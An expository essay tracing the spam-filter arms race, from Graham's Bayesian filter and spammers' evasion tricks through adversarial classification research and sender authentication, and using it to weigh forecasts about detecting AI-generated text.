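# The spam filtering arms race as an analogy for detecting AI-generated content

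## Paul Graham's statistical spam filter and his forecast, 2002–2003

Spam is unwanted email sent in bulk, and a spam filter is software that tries to catch it before the recipient has to read it. Spammers and filter writers have adapted to each other for more than twenty years, and their contest is often used as a guide in arguments about whether software can tell AI-generated text and images from human work. One reason to expect it to be informative is that sending a spam message or generating a short story costs almost nothing, while someone at the other end has to spend time on it. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, 2026) opens with the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld, which stopped accepting submissions in 2023 because so many came from AI. The other reason is that the sender can react to the detector. Fortune (2025) called AI text detection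 part of an escalating arms race, since detectors have to be public to be useful and that openness helps people evade them. Whether the analogy supports any predictions depends on what happened with email.

### Rules, and why Graham gave up on them

Early filters used hand-written rules. Someone listed features that looked like spam, such as the word "Viagra" or a subject line in all capitals, and the program blocked any message that matched. More elaborate filters gave each rule a score. SpamAssassin, the leading open-source filter of this kind, marks a message as spam when the total score of the rules the message triggers exceeds a threshold, typically 5, according to Cormack's *Email Spam Filtering* (2008), a review of the field. Keyword rules had two problems, according to MCP Magazine's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003). The suspicious words also appear in real mail, and spammers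 quickly switched to spellings like "V1agra". Sharing the rules also helped spammers. Cormack notes that they routinely installed SpamAssassin and tested their messages against it before sending.

Paul Graham, a programmer who had sold a startup to Yahoo in 1998, wrote a spam filter to try out a new dialect of the programming language Lisp that he was designing. In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) described first spending about six months on rules. A rule that looked for the single word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection and wrongly flagged only 1.2% of his real mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and each time he made the rules stricter, they flagged more real mail.

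A spam filter can flag a legitimate email, which is a false positive, or miss a spam message, which is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of *legitimate* mail flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of *spam* let through. Moving the filter's threshold usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Graham thought that for most users losing a real email was an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam. He also noticed that false positives get more dangerous as filters improve, because people stop checking the spam folder.

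### How the filter works

His replacement was a Bayesian spam filter, which learns from sorted mail how strongly each word indicates spam, then combines the words of a new message into one probability that it is spam. Graham started with two collections of about 4,000 messages each, one of spam and one of legitimate mail. The program split every message into words, including its headers (the technical lines that record the sender and route) and formatting code, and counted how often each word occurred in each collection.

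Suppose a word occurs *b* times in *B* spam messages and *g* times in *G* legitimate ones. Its spam probability is then

*p* = (*b*/*B*) / (*b*/*B* + 2*g*/*G*)

with each of the two fractions capped at 1. The 2 is there on purpose. Graham counted every legitimate occurrence double to bias the filter against false positives, having found by trial and error that this worked well. He skipped words with too few occurrences to judge, and he kept every probability between .01 and .99, so that a word found only in spam scores .99 and never quite amounts to proof. Graham (2002), in *Will Filters Kill Spam?*, gave a simplified example without the doubling: if "cash" occurs in 200 of 1,000 spams and 3 of 500 real emails, its probability is .2 / (.2 + .006), or .971. Doubling the legitimate count would lower that to about .943.

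When a new message arrives, the program picks out the fifteen words whose probabilities lie furthest from a neutral .5, in either direction. A word it has never seen gets .4, on the theory that spam vocabulary is all too familiar. It then combines the fifteen:

*P* = *p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ / (*p*₁*p*₂…*p*₁₅ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*₁₅))

Anything above .9 goes into the spam folder.

Graham illustrated the calculation with two words from his mail, "sex", which had a spam probability of .97, and "sexy", which had .99. The product of the two is .9603, the product of their complements (.03 and .01) is .0003, and .9603 / .9606 is 99.97%. Innocent words lower the probability just as strongly. Adding one word at .01 to those two reduces the result to 97%, which is still spam, and adding a second reduces it to about 25%, so the message gets through. One such word for Graham was "Lisp", which appeared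 in plenty of his mail and in none of his spam, so it worked as a kind of password. One spam that beat his filter happened to contain "perl", "python" and the surname of a friend.

The formula treats each word as independent evidence, which makes it a form of naive Bayes classifier. It also assumes that spam and real mail are equally likely before the program looks at any words. The independence assumption is false. In Cormack's example, messages that mention "sildenafil" tend to mention "Viagra" too, so the filter counts much the same evidence twice and its probabilities come out too extreme. A score of 99.97% therefore shouldn't be read as a literal three in ten thousand chance of being wrong. This weakens one of Graham's arguments for his filter, that it yields a real probability while a SpamAssassin score is a number nobody can interpret. The method still sorts mail into two piles quite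 well despite the error, and Graham found that it hardly mattered where he put the threshold, because few messages scored near the middle.

### The results, and the papers that came first

Graham reported missing fewer than 5 spams per 1,000, with no false positives. These are impressive results, but he tested the filter only on his own mail, which he sorted and scored himself. He had about 4,000 legitimate emails, and finding no errors in a sample that size is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 4,000. Graham's defence was that he was proposing a separate filter for each user, trained on that user's mail. That is a fair point, but the test doesn't show how well the filter would work for someone who gets a lot of sales talk from real business contacts, or who won't sort the training mail.

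Graham (2003), in *Better Bayesian Filtering*, credited earlier work on Bayesian filtering to two papers from a 1998 conference, which he learned about from readers. One of them, *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), already contained much of his reasoning: users have to keep retuning hand-made rules as junk mail changes, a filter that learns can adapt to those changes and to one person's mail, and flagging a real message is much worse than missing a junk one. Their filter therefore flagged a message only if it computed a probability of junk above 99.9%. In a week-long test on one user's 222 messages, it caught 36 of the 45 junk messages (80%) and flagged 3 of the 177 real ones. One of those three was spam that somebody had forwarded with a comment, and the other two were news stories the user didn't much care about, so Sahami and colleagues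 judged the filter practical for commercial use. Cormack disagreed because the test was small, the live results were much worse than those on stored mail, and the error rate looked too high for the purpose.

The other 1998 filter, by Patrick Pantel and Dekang Lin, caught 92% of spam with 1.16% false positives. Graham suggested several reasons for the gap between these figures and his own. Pantel and Lin had trained their filter on only 160 spams and 466 real emails, ignored the headers, used all the words in a message where he used the fifteen most telling, and included no bias against false positives. He hadn't tried to reproduce their results, so these explanations are informed guesses. In a 2004 interview with ;login:, the magazine of the computing association USENIX, he claimed credit for a variant "that worked well and was easy to implement". Earlier filters had performed so badly that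 people thought filtering was a dead end, but any sceptic could program Graham's and test it. By December 2002 there were more than 30 statistical filters, though Graham thought this was mainly because spam had become bad enough for people to pay attention.

The January 2003 version kept the arithmetic but changed what counted as a word. It distinguished capitals from small letters, kept exclamation marks, and labelled words by where they appeared. The old filter gave every form of "free" a spam probability of .7602, while the new one gave plain "free" in the body .6546 and "FREE" in the subject line .9999. The vocabulary grew from about 23,000 items to 187,000. If a form was not in the vocabulary, such as "FREE!!!" in a subject line, the filter used less specific versions of it.

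Over one month Graham received about 1,750 spams and four got through, a catch rate of about 99.75%. He also had his first false positives, five out of about 7,740 legitimate emails, or .06%. One was a message from Egypt written entirely in capitals, which the filter would have let through before he improved it. He put little weight on the .06% because the sample was small and some messages are hard for anyone to classify. For instance, he left out of the count a reply he had obtained from a bulk mailer by posing as a customer. By now he regarded false positives as bugs and missed spam as a performance issue.

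### The forecast

Graham thought filters might end spam altogether, and his case for this rests on several claims that could turn out true or false separately.

The message is the spammer's weak point, because spammers can get around any other barrier but still have to deliver a message that sells something. A mortgage offer that avoids "mortgage", "rate" and "borrow" is hard to write. Graham predicted that filters would force spammers to cut their emails to a line of bland text and a link, and that filters could still identify these emails by their headers and web address. Cormack later made the point more generally, writing that spam needs a payload, something for the recipient to act on, and that this may help a filter identify it. Early on, Graham did notice an exception: spams posing as a note from a woman on a dating site used the same vocabulary as ordinary email.

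*Filters that learn evolve with the spam.* Graham compared most earlier defences to pesticides that breed resistant insects. When spammers change their spelling, a statistical filter needs only new examples, not a new rule. Graham reported in *So Far, So Good* (2003) that by August of that year "Viagra" had a spam probability of .9848 in his mail and "V1agra" had one of .9998, so the disguised spelling was stronger evidence of spam than the normal one.

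Filters trained on each user's mail are hard for spammers to design messages around. A spammer can keep a copy of a shared filter and adjust a message until it passes. But if every recipient's filter has different probabilities, the spammer has to send a test mailing for every adjustment. For this reason, Graham was not optimistic about filters that work for a whole network at once.

Graham's most ambitious claim was the economic one, that lower response rates would make spammers stop. Spam drew at best 15 responses per million messages, against 3,000 per million for a mailed catalogue, and was profitable only because a million messages cost as little as $200 to send. On those figures, each response cost the spammer about $13. If filters stopped 95% of the messages, that cost would rise twentyfold, to about $267, and Graham doubted that many spammers had the margins to absorb the increase.

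Graham said the last claim depended on whether the 15 people in a million who respond to spam stop seeing it, and they are probably the people least likely to train a filter. He therefore urged AOL and Microsoft to start every customer off with a filter built from all their users' mail. This is in some tension with the argument for personal filters, since spammers can practise on a common starting filter. He hoped that ordinary clicking would then train each copy separately. He expected people to see less spam even if it did not disappear.

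Graham also proposed testing any such plan, including his own, by asking how well spammers could get past the filter "if the spammers knew exactly what you were doing". He answered that they could only use more innocent words or fewer incriminating ones. Adding random words, a crude form of what was later called good-word padding, would do little, because neutral words never rank among the fifteen the filter uses to score a message, and the truly innocent ones (friends' names, terms from one's work) differ for each recipient.

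In *Anti-spam "killer app"?* (2002), posted to a developers' mailing list on 17 August, within days of the essay, Lawrence argued that the method was just a finer-grained scoring system and that spammers would start writing spam that looked statistically more like real mail. An undated essay from the same period, *Spam Filtering's Last Stand*, gives the fullest version of the objection, predicting that spammers would build their own Bayesian filters from publicly available mail and write messages that passed them. Such messages would have no obvious signs of spam left, so people would also find them harder to spot, and marking them as spam would teach the filter to distrust ordinary phrases. The essay ends by predicting that Bayesian filters would stop working within a year of wide deployment.

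Graham and his critic expected almost the same kind of spam, a short, harmless-looking note with a link. Graham thought that few people would click, and that a filter could follow the link and judge the page. His critic thought that following links would only move the arms race to the linked pages, and that personalised filters were much weaker than their supporters believed.

A year after the original essay, Graham judged that filters were winning. He was still catching over 99.7% of his spam, and the remaining 0.3% was mostly bland notes with a link. Every attempt to hide incriminating words had made messages easier to catch, and he thought spammers were likely to succeed only by rewriting the whole pitch in less spammy language. Each spammer would have to do that work, because the software they shared could insert random words or misspell things but couldn't rephrase a message. "It would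 take AI to do that," he wrote. AOL had only recently released its own Bayesian filters, and he had been seeing spam designed to beat such filters for just a couple of months.

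## How spammers adapted and how Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest, 2003–2005

### Disguising the words

By 2003 spammers were trying both of the responses Graham had expected, using fewer incriminating words and adding more innocent ones. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, gave examples of the first approach from real messages, such as "v.ia.g.ra" and "Mo|ney Back Guaran|tee!". Some spammers put HTML comments, which don't appear on screen, in the middle of words, so the recipient read "Click here" while a simple filter found only fragments. Computerworld's *Uh-oh*, a report from a spam conference at MIT, describes a more elaborate trick, which John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the open-source filter POPFile, called the "most dastardly thing" he had seen so far. The spammer wrote words vertically in the code and used a table to turn them horizontal on screen.

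These disguises worked against lists of forbidden words, but a filter that learns soon treats a broken-up word as evidence of spam, just as it did "V1agra". In Graham's mail, the letter S alone in a subject line had a spam probability of .9427. A new misspelling helps only until the filter has seen it a few times, so a spammer has to be nearly the first to use it. Replacing the text with a picture didn't help either, because the code that displays a picture, especially the web address in it, was also typical of spam.

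### Good-word padding

In the second approach, good-word padding, spammers add words typical of legitimate mail to outweigh the sales pitch. The effect is easiest to follow in odds, the probability that a message is spam divided by the probability that it isn't. A word with a spam probability of .99 has odds of 99 to 1, and a word at .01 has odds of 1 to 99, so each .01 word the spammer adds divides the message's odds by 99. Graham's message with "sex" and "sexy" starts at about 3,200 to 1, so two such words were enough to lower its spam probability from 99.97% to about 25%.

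Most spam was harder to get past the filter than this two-word example. Graham described a typical message in which all fifteen of the words that counted had a spam probability of .99. A spammer would have to fill eight of the fifteen places with words at .01, because filling only seven would still leave odds of 99 to 1 that the message was spam.

The spammer also has to know which words those are. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published tests and concluded that random words don't work. In his own test, only 0.04% of the spams he padded with random words got through. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, found that random dictionary words made a message look slightly more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already using them.

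Adding common English words worked better, at least against some filters. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu (2004) made 1,000 versions of one short spam, adding 100 common words to each. SpamBayes classified 943 of them as legitimate, but the filter CRM114 caught all 1,000. Graham-Cumming notes that critics objected to the test because the messages had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters rely on heavily.

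Lowd and Meek selected words more carefully, using ones that were common in news articles and rare in a public archive of spam. They estimated that adding 112 such words would get half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter, without the spammer testing a message on it. But they had trained a single filter on 500,000 messages from many users of Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, whereas Graham's defence was that each person should have their own filter, with good words that a spammer couldn't guess. They had also set the filter to flag 10% of legitimate mail, though some of that 10% was really spam that users had mislabelled.

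Graham-Cumming tested that defence in 2004. He sent 10,000 padded spams to a single user, each with a hidden remote image that let the sender see when the user opened the message. From those that got through, he worked out a small set of words that would beat that user's filter. So a spammer can learn a person's good words. But 10,000 messages is a lot of work for one inbox, and the user can prevent the attack by switching off remote images.

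### The contest as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and three other computer scientists at the University of Washington set out to build the spammer's reaction into the filter. Adversarial classification means sorting items into classes when someone alters them to get them misclassified. The researchers saw the same problem in fraud detection, web search and counter-terrorism, and used spam as their test case.

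Spam also changes for reasons unrelated to filters. Fawcett noted that advertisements for playing cards showing "Iraq's Most Wanted" surged in April 2003 and soon faded, and that the word "christmas" became much more common late in the year. Researchers call this concept drift, and a filter can follow it by learning from recent mail. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that methods for handling drift account for data that changes over time, but not for changes that depend on the filter, as when a spammer adds a word because the filter treats it as innocent. A filter's accuracy on stored mail can therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy once spammers react.

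Dalvi and colleagues' model has two players, a filter and a spammer. The filter gains 1 point for every message it sorts correctly and loses 1 for every spam it lets through. It loses 10, 100 or 1,000 points for every legitimate message it flags, depending on the version of the experiment. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam that gets through and loses points for every change, for example 1 per added word. The spammer's deductions represent lost sales, since a spammer won't alter an email so much that it no longer sells the product.

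Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Finding one here generally takes far too much computation, so Dalvi and colleagues had the players take turns. The filter learns from mail the spammer hasn't altered, the spammer finds the best disguise against that filter, and the filter then adjusts to the disguise.

The spammer's problem depends on a quantity they called the gap:

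gap(*x*) = ln [*P*(spam | *x*) / *P*(legitimate | *x*)] − *T*

The first term is the log-odds of message *x*, the natural logarithm of the odds used above. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each word adds to or subtracts from the total. The filter's payoffs determine the threshold, *T*. With a penalty of 10, flagging a message is worthwhile only if the odds that it is spam exceed (1 + 10)/(1 + 1), or 5.5 to 1, a probability of about 85%. The required probability rises to about 98% with a penalty of 100 and 99.8% with a penalty of 1,000. The filter flags every message with a positive gap.

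In an invented spam, "cheap" contributes 1.5 to the log-odds and "pills" contributes 2.5, for a total of 4.0 if everything else is ignored. With a penalty of 10, *T* is ln 5.5, or about 1.7, so the gap is 2.3 and the filter flags the message. Adding "linguistics" would lower the total by 1.5, and adding "grammar" would lower it by 1.0. Neither is enough alone, but together they bring the total down to 1.5, just under the threshold, at a cost of 2 in lost sales. Since getting through is worth 20, the spammer adds both. If each word cost 11, adding both would cost 22, so the spammer would send the message unchanged.

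The same example shows that protecting legitimate mail can make the filter easier to evade. With a penalty of 100, the threshold rises to 3.9, the gap shrinks to 0.1, and "grammar" alone gets the message through.

A spammer can change a real message in thousands of ways. When every added word carries the same penalty for the spammer, he can just add the most innocent words first. When the penalties differ, finding the set of words that gets past the filter with the lowest total penalty is a version of the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. Dalvi and colleagues gave an algorithm that quickly approximates the answer.

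Suppose the filter then receives the message "cheap pills linguistics grammar". The plain filter estimates how often spam contains all four words by chance, which is almost never. The adversary-aware filter adds up the probabilities of all the original messages that the spammer would have turned into this one, including "cheap pills" alone. If "linguistics" and "grammar" each appear in 1% of unaltered spam, "cheap pills" without either word is 99 × 99, or about 9,800, times as common as "cheap pills" with both. This raises the odds that the message is spam by at least that factor, so the filter flags it.

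### Results on the Ling-Spam collection

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams the list had received. In one version, the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words. In another, the spammer could replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, at a cost of 1 per replacement. The table shows how many of the 481 spams the filters missed at each penalty.

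| Filter and type of tampering | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain naive Bayes, no tampering | 94 | 124 | 165 |
| Plain naive Bayes, words added | 481 | 481 | 481 |
| Adversary-aware, words added | 93 | 123 | 164 |
| Plain naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 | 413 | 414 |
| Adversary-aware, synonyms | 164 | 196 | 229 |

Adding twenty words was enough to get every spam past the plain filter. The adversary-aware filter fully offset this attack. In the added-words test, it flagged no legitimate mail at any penalty for false alarms, while the plain filter had flagged one or two messages. Higher penalties make both filters flag less mail, so they miss more spam. At a penalty of 1,000, wrongly flagging one legitimate email counts for more than missing all 481 spams.

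Swapping words for synonyms got fewer messages past the plain filter than padding did, since many words have no suitable synonym, but the adversary-aware filter recovered much less of the loss. At a penalty of 10, it still missed 164 spams and flagged one legitimate message. Swapping removes incriminating words that padding leaves in place, and it is closer to what tools for rewriting AI text now do.

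Ordinary differences between email collections reduced the filters' accuracy far less. Dalvi and colleagues trained the filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on a separate set of emails about conferences and jobs, mixed with other spam. The filters did only marginally worse than when they were trained on the second set. This supports the researchers' claim that a reacting spammer is a different problem from drift.

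The recovery from 481 misses to 93 is less impressive than it looks, though. No real spammers took part, and the filter was tested only against the tampering it was designed for, with the correct costs and limit. A linguistics list also has a distinctive vocabulary, which probably made good words easy to find.

### Why the two sides never settled

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds on Ling-Spam, with the spammer adding words. After each round, the spammer trained a new naive Bayes model on the current filter's decisions and designed the next disguise to beat that model. The adversary-aware filter did better than the plain one in every round, but the game never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's payoff alternated between two values.

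This happened because good words went in and out of use. Suppose "linguistics" is one of the strongest signs of legitimate mail in the first round. The spammer adds it to every message, it becomes common in spam, and the next filter stops counting it as a sign of legitimate mail. The spammer then switches to other words. "Linguistics" again appears mostly in legitimate mail, the filter counts it as a good word again, and the spammer goes back to using it.

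An arms race can thus go on indefinitely without either side getting steadily stronger. But this result comes from modelling a very simple spammer, who can only add words and assumes each time that the filter is naive Bayes. Dalvi and colleagues left open how the game would go if both players looked further ahead, and they expected filters always to need regular human attention.

### What the spammer knows

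The model assumes that each player knows the other's costs and payoffs, and that the spammer knows the probability the filter gives to every word. Dalvi and colleagues conceded that this was unlikely in practice but thought each side could make a rough guess. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption of perfect knowledge "unrealistic" and instead modelled a spammer who learns by experiment.

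In Lowd and Meek's model, the spammer has a test account behind the filter, one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. The spammer wants a message that gets through and is as close as possible to the ideal sales pitch. He starts from the accepted message and edits it towards the pitch, sending each new version to the test account. Each edit either removes one difference from the pitch or replaces two differences with one, and he keeps it only if the filter still accepts the message. Lowd and Meek proved that when no such edit is left, the message differs from the pitch by at most twice as many words as the closest message the filter would accept. The proof covers naive Bayes and other filters that add up a weight for each word, and it assumes that each changed word weakens the pitch equally.

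In tests on filters trained with Hotmail data, the procedure did better than the guarantee and never made more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. Against naive Bayes, the median disguise took 23 changes. Finding a disguise took a median of 261,000 test messages, or about 25,000 if the spammer tried only the 1,000 most common words. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes in which the procedure couldn't get started.

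A spammer can save a lot of effort by looking for words that work in any message. Lowd and Meek found that about 3,100 test messages were enough to build a list from which 59 words would get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes. With about 62,000 test messages, 29 words were enough. They considered it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spams through, but thought that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. This gives some support to Graham's preference for personal filters. Perfect knowledge of the filter matters less than it first appears, because a spammer can learn most of what he needs by sending test messages, and needs few of them per spam when many people share a filter.

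The assumption that the filter has accurate information about the spammer is just as doubtful. In *Adversarial classification*, Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) described the model as pioneering but considered shared knowledge unrealistic in security. The original model treats it as certain whether the spammer would turn one message into another, so each possible original of a received message counts fully or not at all. Naveiro and colleagues instead weighted each possible original by the probability that the spammer would make that change, given uncertainty about the spammer's costs and beliefs.

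### Clean training mail and a spammer who doesn't look ahead

Dalvi and colleagues also assumed that nobody had tampered with the filter's initial training mail. Real filters keep learning from the spam they receive, so spam padded with ordinary words can make them treat those words as signs of spam, as the essay *Spam Filtering's Last Stand* had predicted. Graham-Cumming cites a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam in a filter's training and test mail. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming then tried corrupting the training data in a different way and needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered. He concluded that such poisoning is real but either impractical or possible to defeat.

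The model's most damaging assumption is that the spammer believes the plain filter is still in use. The adversary-aware filter is built on the assumption that every spammer who can profitably disguise a message will do so. If a blatant spam arrives that the spammer could have disguised for less than 20, the filter calculates a zero probability that it came from a spammer and lets it through. This is also why the filter flagged so little legitimate mail, since it treats suspicious messages that were left undisguised as innocent. A spammer who found out about the adjustment could stop disguising anything.

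Li and Vorobeychik (2018) made this criticism in a more general form in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*. They wrote that Dalvi and colleagues had modelled only the first two steps of the game, and that the spammer in the model never responds optimally to the improved filter. Dalvi and colleagues had called their own paper a first step and listed this problem as future work. The criticism therefore mainly limits what anyone can conclude from the 93 misses, which show how well a filter can do when it moves last.

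In practice, people can retrain a filter after spammers adapt. Lowd and Meek found that frequent retraining was the only effective defence. Under their stronger padding attack, naive Bayes blocked 87% less spam, but after retraining on mail that included padded spam, it blocked slightly more than before the attack. However, the padding came from the same word list both times. Lowd and Meek said they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can be retrained faster than spammers can find new words.

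Li and Vorobeychik were less hopeful about retraining of this kind, because spammers adapt quickly and people have to label many new messages each time. They proposed retraining the filter before real spammers attack. A program trains a filter, generates the best disguises against it, adds them to the training data and trains again, until it finds no new disguises. The program still needs a model of what spammers can change and how much each change hurts them.

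## What contained email spam, and the forecasts for AI-generated content drawn from it

Spam still made up 44.99% of all email sent worldwide in 2025, according to Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*. The security company bases this figure on its own monitoring and counts scams, malware and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money) as spam, along with unwanted advertising (Kaspersky, 2026).

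Most people see very little spam. Somanchi (2015), in *The mail you want, not the spam you don’t*, wrote on Google's behalf that less than 0.1% of the mail in the average Gmail inbox was spam. Van Allen (2015), in *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*, reported Google's figure that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder. Kumaran (2022), also of Google, wrote that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. This is roughly consistent with Somanchi's figure, since if 45% of incoming mail is spam and a filter stops 99.9% of it, about 0.08% of what reaches the inbox is spam. All these figures come from Google, which can't easily count spam that neither its filter nor its users notice. Still, they are slightly better than Graham's 2003 results on his own mail, even though Gmail serves billions of people.

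### Checking who sent a message

Email lets senders write any address in the "From" line, so early filters couldn't trust it. Sender authentication checks that a message really comes from the domain it names (the part of the address after the @). Google's *Email sender guidelines* cover three methods, including SPF and DKIM. With SPF, the domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving server checks the list. With DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver verifies using a key that the domain's owner has published.

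A spammer could pass both the SPF and DKIM checks for their own domain while writing a bank's address in the "From" line. DMARC addresses this by requiring the domain that passed to match the one the recipient sees. It also lets the domain's owner tell receiving servers what to do with messages that fail.

A spammer can authenticate his own domain too, so authentication doesn't show that anyone wants the message. But it gives each sender a name that others can't easily forge, so a provider can keep a record of how that sender behaves, called the sender's reputation. Google tracks volume and complaints for each domain and each IP address (the numerical address of the sending server). When users report a domain's messages as spam, its reputation falls and more of its later mail goes to the spam folder. Google also limits senders who suddenly increase their volume, so a spammer who ruins one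 domain can't register another and immediately send a million messages from it.

Content filters and sender reputation make up for each other's weaknesses. A bland message may get past the filter, but if it annoys enough recipients, their complaints count against the sender's next mailing. A new domain has little reputation to judge, so filtering has to rely more on the content of its messages. In 2019 Google added new machine learning to its learned filters and rules, and blocked about 100 million more spam messages a day. Some of these came from new domains that hid a little spam among legitimate messages. Google's figures cover the whole system, so they don't show how much each part contributes.

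Since February 2024 Google has required all senders to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF or DKIM. Anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day must use both, plus DMARC, and include one-click unsubscribe in marketing mail. Senders must also keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a domain that reaches the daily threshold even once is permanently classed as a bulk sender. A bulk sender that exceeds the complaint limit can't get Google's help with delivery problems until it has stayed under the limit for seven consecutive days. In November 2025 Google stepped up enforcement, including by rejecting mail outright if it breaks the rules. Yahoo's requirements are similar but don't define a bulk sender, according to the email software company GMass. Microsoft followed in May 2025, according to the compliance guide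 *Google and Yahoo Bulk Sender Requirements*.

Some spammers now exploit the reputations of legitimate companies. Kaspersky describes a campaign from summer 2025 in which attackers put the domains of real industrial companies in the "From" line and sent infected documents through a reputable cloud provider's servers, so the technical details looked authentic. Other spammers spread investment scams through Google Docs and Google Forms.

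### How Graham's forecast turned out

Graham was right that people would see much less spam and that learning filters would keep up with spammers' changes of wording. The anonymous critic who expected Bayesian filters to last a year was too pessimistic about learning filters in general, although Gmail had added a neural network by 2015.

His claim that the message is the spammer's weak point was only partly right. Spam still has to give the recipient something to act on, but spammers have found ways to hide it, such as in a password-protected archive or behind a link to a Google service, whose address doesn't look suspicious. The sender also turned out to be a weak point once providers could check who it was.

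Graham was mostly wrong about personal filters. Gmail's filter is partly personal, since it is less likely to mark mail from a recipient's contacts as spam. But it also pools its users' complaints, so one person's report helps protect everyone else. Spammers can test messages against a shared filter, as he feared, but Google's volume limits probably make this slower and more expensive.

The economic claim failed. If filters stop 99.9% of messages, Graham's figure of $13 per response rises to about $13,000, and spammers should have quit long ago. One likely reason they haven't is that a successful message can now earn much more. Many of Kaspersky's examples involve stolen accounts, malware or investment fraud, where one victim may lose far more than a spammer could earn from a mortgage enquiry. Spammers can also target mailboxes with weaker filters than Gmail's.

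### Three forecasts for AI-generated content

Ben Colman, who founded the detection company Reality Defender, expects AI-generated content to become a managed nuisance like spam. In an April 2024 Anchorage Daily News article, *The AI deepfake apocalypse is here*, he predicted that security software would routinely scan for deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video made with AI), just as Gmail filters out obvious spam. Colman sells such scanners, and his prediction could come true even if they caught only careless fakes and missed good ones. In the same article, Soheil Feizi, a researcher at the University of Maryland, predicted that detection would be "almost impossible in five years".

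Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, give more of an argument for the managed-nuisance view. They answer the objection that people can always adjust a language model until it gets past the latest detector. As a precedent, they cite the arms race over detecting automated social media accounts, which researchers have kept up since 2010. They recommend monitoring a detector after its release, looking for its weaknesses before attackers find them, and retraining it. The detection company Pangram Labs already collects texts that confuse its detector and retrains on them, and its detector did much better than the other ready-made ones on Thorat and Caines's test.

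This is close to what Lowd and Meek recommended for spam, and it has the same weakness, that the defender has to find out what attackers are doing. Thorat and Caines's results show how badly a detector can fail on unfamiliar text. One of their classifiers did well on their test set, but when they tried it on student essays from other sources, it wrongly flagged at least 91% of the human-written ones. Another, trained with a different method, flagged under 1%.

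Others expect detectors to lose. The security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2023), "I don't think the detectors are going to win this arms race." His short post relied mainly on OpenAI's statement that detectors didn't work and that students could evade them with small edits. He and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argued the point more fully in *AI-Generated Text Is Overwhelming Institutions* (Schneier on Security, February 2026). They think it unlikely that any editor or technology can keep telling human from machine writing, and they note that nobody can switch the technology off because highly capable models can run on a laptop. In their view, magazines that want only human work will have to limit submissions to authors they trust. Clarkesworld has reopened to submissions and claims it can separate human from AI stories adequately, but Schneier and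 Sanders doubt that anyone knows how long this will last.

Eric Mitchell, who developed the detector DetectGPT at Stanford and then joined OpenAI, suggested at a seminar that "evasion might just be easier than detection". According to the Hoover Institution's account, he worried about what would happen once people trained models specifically to be hard to detect. He still saw a use for detectors, which can pick out suspicious texts for people to review. He also thought it was much easier to identify a model's output by monitoring the model where people access it than by examining the text later.

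A third view is that content filters help but can't do the job alone. Patrick McKenzie, a software engineer and writer, drew this lesson from Bayesian spam filtering in a 2026 podcast, *How AI detection actually works, with Pangram's Max Spero*. He argued that a filter with 99.99% accuracy still loses to someone who can make unlimited attempts, because a spammer who sends 10 million messages gets 1,000 through. In his account, combining filters with the reputation of IP addresses saved email. Legitimate-looking addresses are limited and cost something to get, and a spammer who abuses one loses it. He suggested that academics who repeatedly pass off AI work as their own might similarly lose standing, either informally or through a score that somebody keeps. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, agreed that reputation would matter but was confident that detectors wouldn't lose. He expected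 either a long contest between detectors and evasion tools or a detector general enough that no simple rewriting tool could beat it.

McKenzie's argument fits the history of email best, but unlimited attempts work differently for a student. An email provider can see a spammer's failed attempts and hold them against him. A student can test many drafts on a public detector at home and hand in only the one that passes, so the teacher sees a single attempt, and the student's reputation suffers only if that one fails. Spammers did something similar when they tested messages on their own copies of SpamAssassin, where no reputation system could observe them.

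Only some of these people mention spam, including Colman, McKenzie and the statistician Ambuj Tewari. In his 2025 Fortune article, Tewari likened training a detector to filtering spam but still expected detectors not to gain a lasting advantage. Schneier, Sanders and Mitchell mention only an arms race, and Thorat and Caines base their argument on social media bots. Two papers on the theory of AI detection, by Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) and Schnell (2026), cite neither Graham nor Dalvi and colleagues. So most of the pessimists aren't drawing on the history of email, and the success of spam filters refutes them only if the two problems are alike in the relevant ways.

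### Where the comparison may fail

Spam has to carry a pitch, a link or an infected file, but AI text need not contain anything that human text lacks, because an essay only has to read like a good essay. Disguise is also easier than in Dalvi and colleagues' model, because a student loses very little by rewording an essay as long as the argument stays intact. Graham thought spammers would need AI to rephrase a whole pitch, and that AI is now available to anyone.

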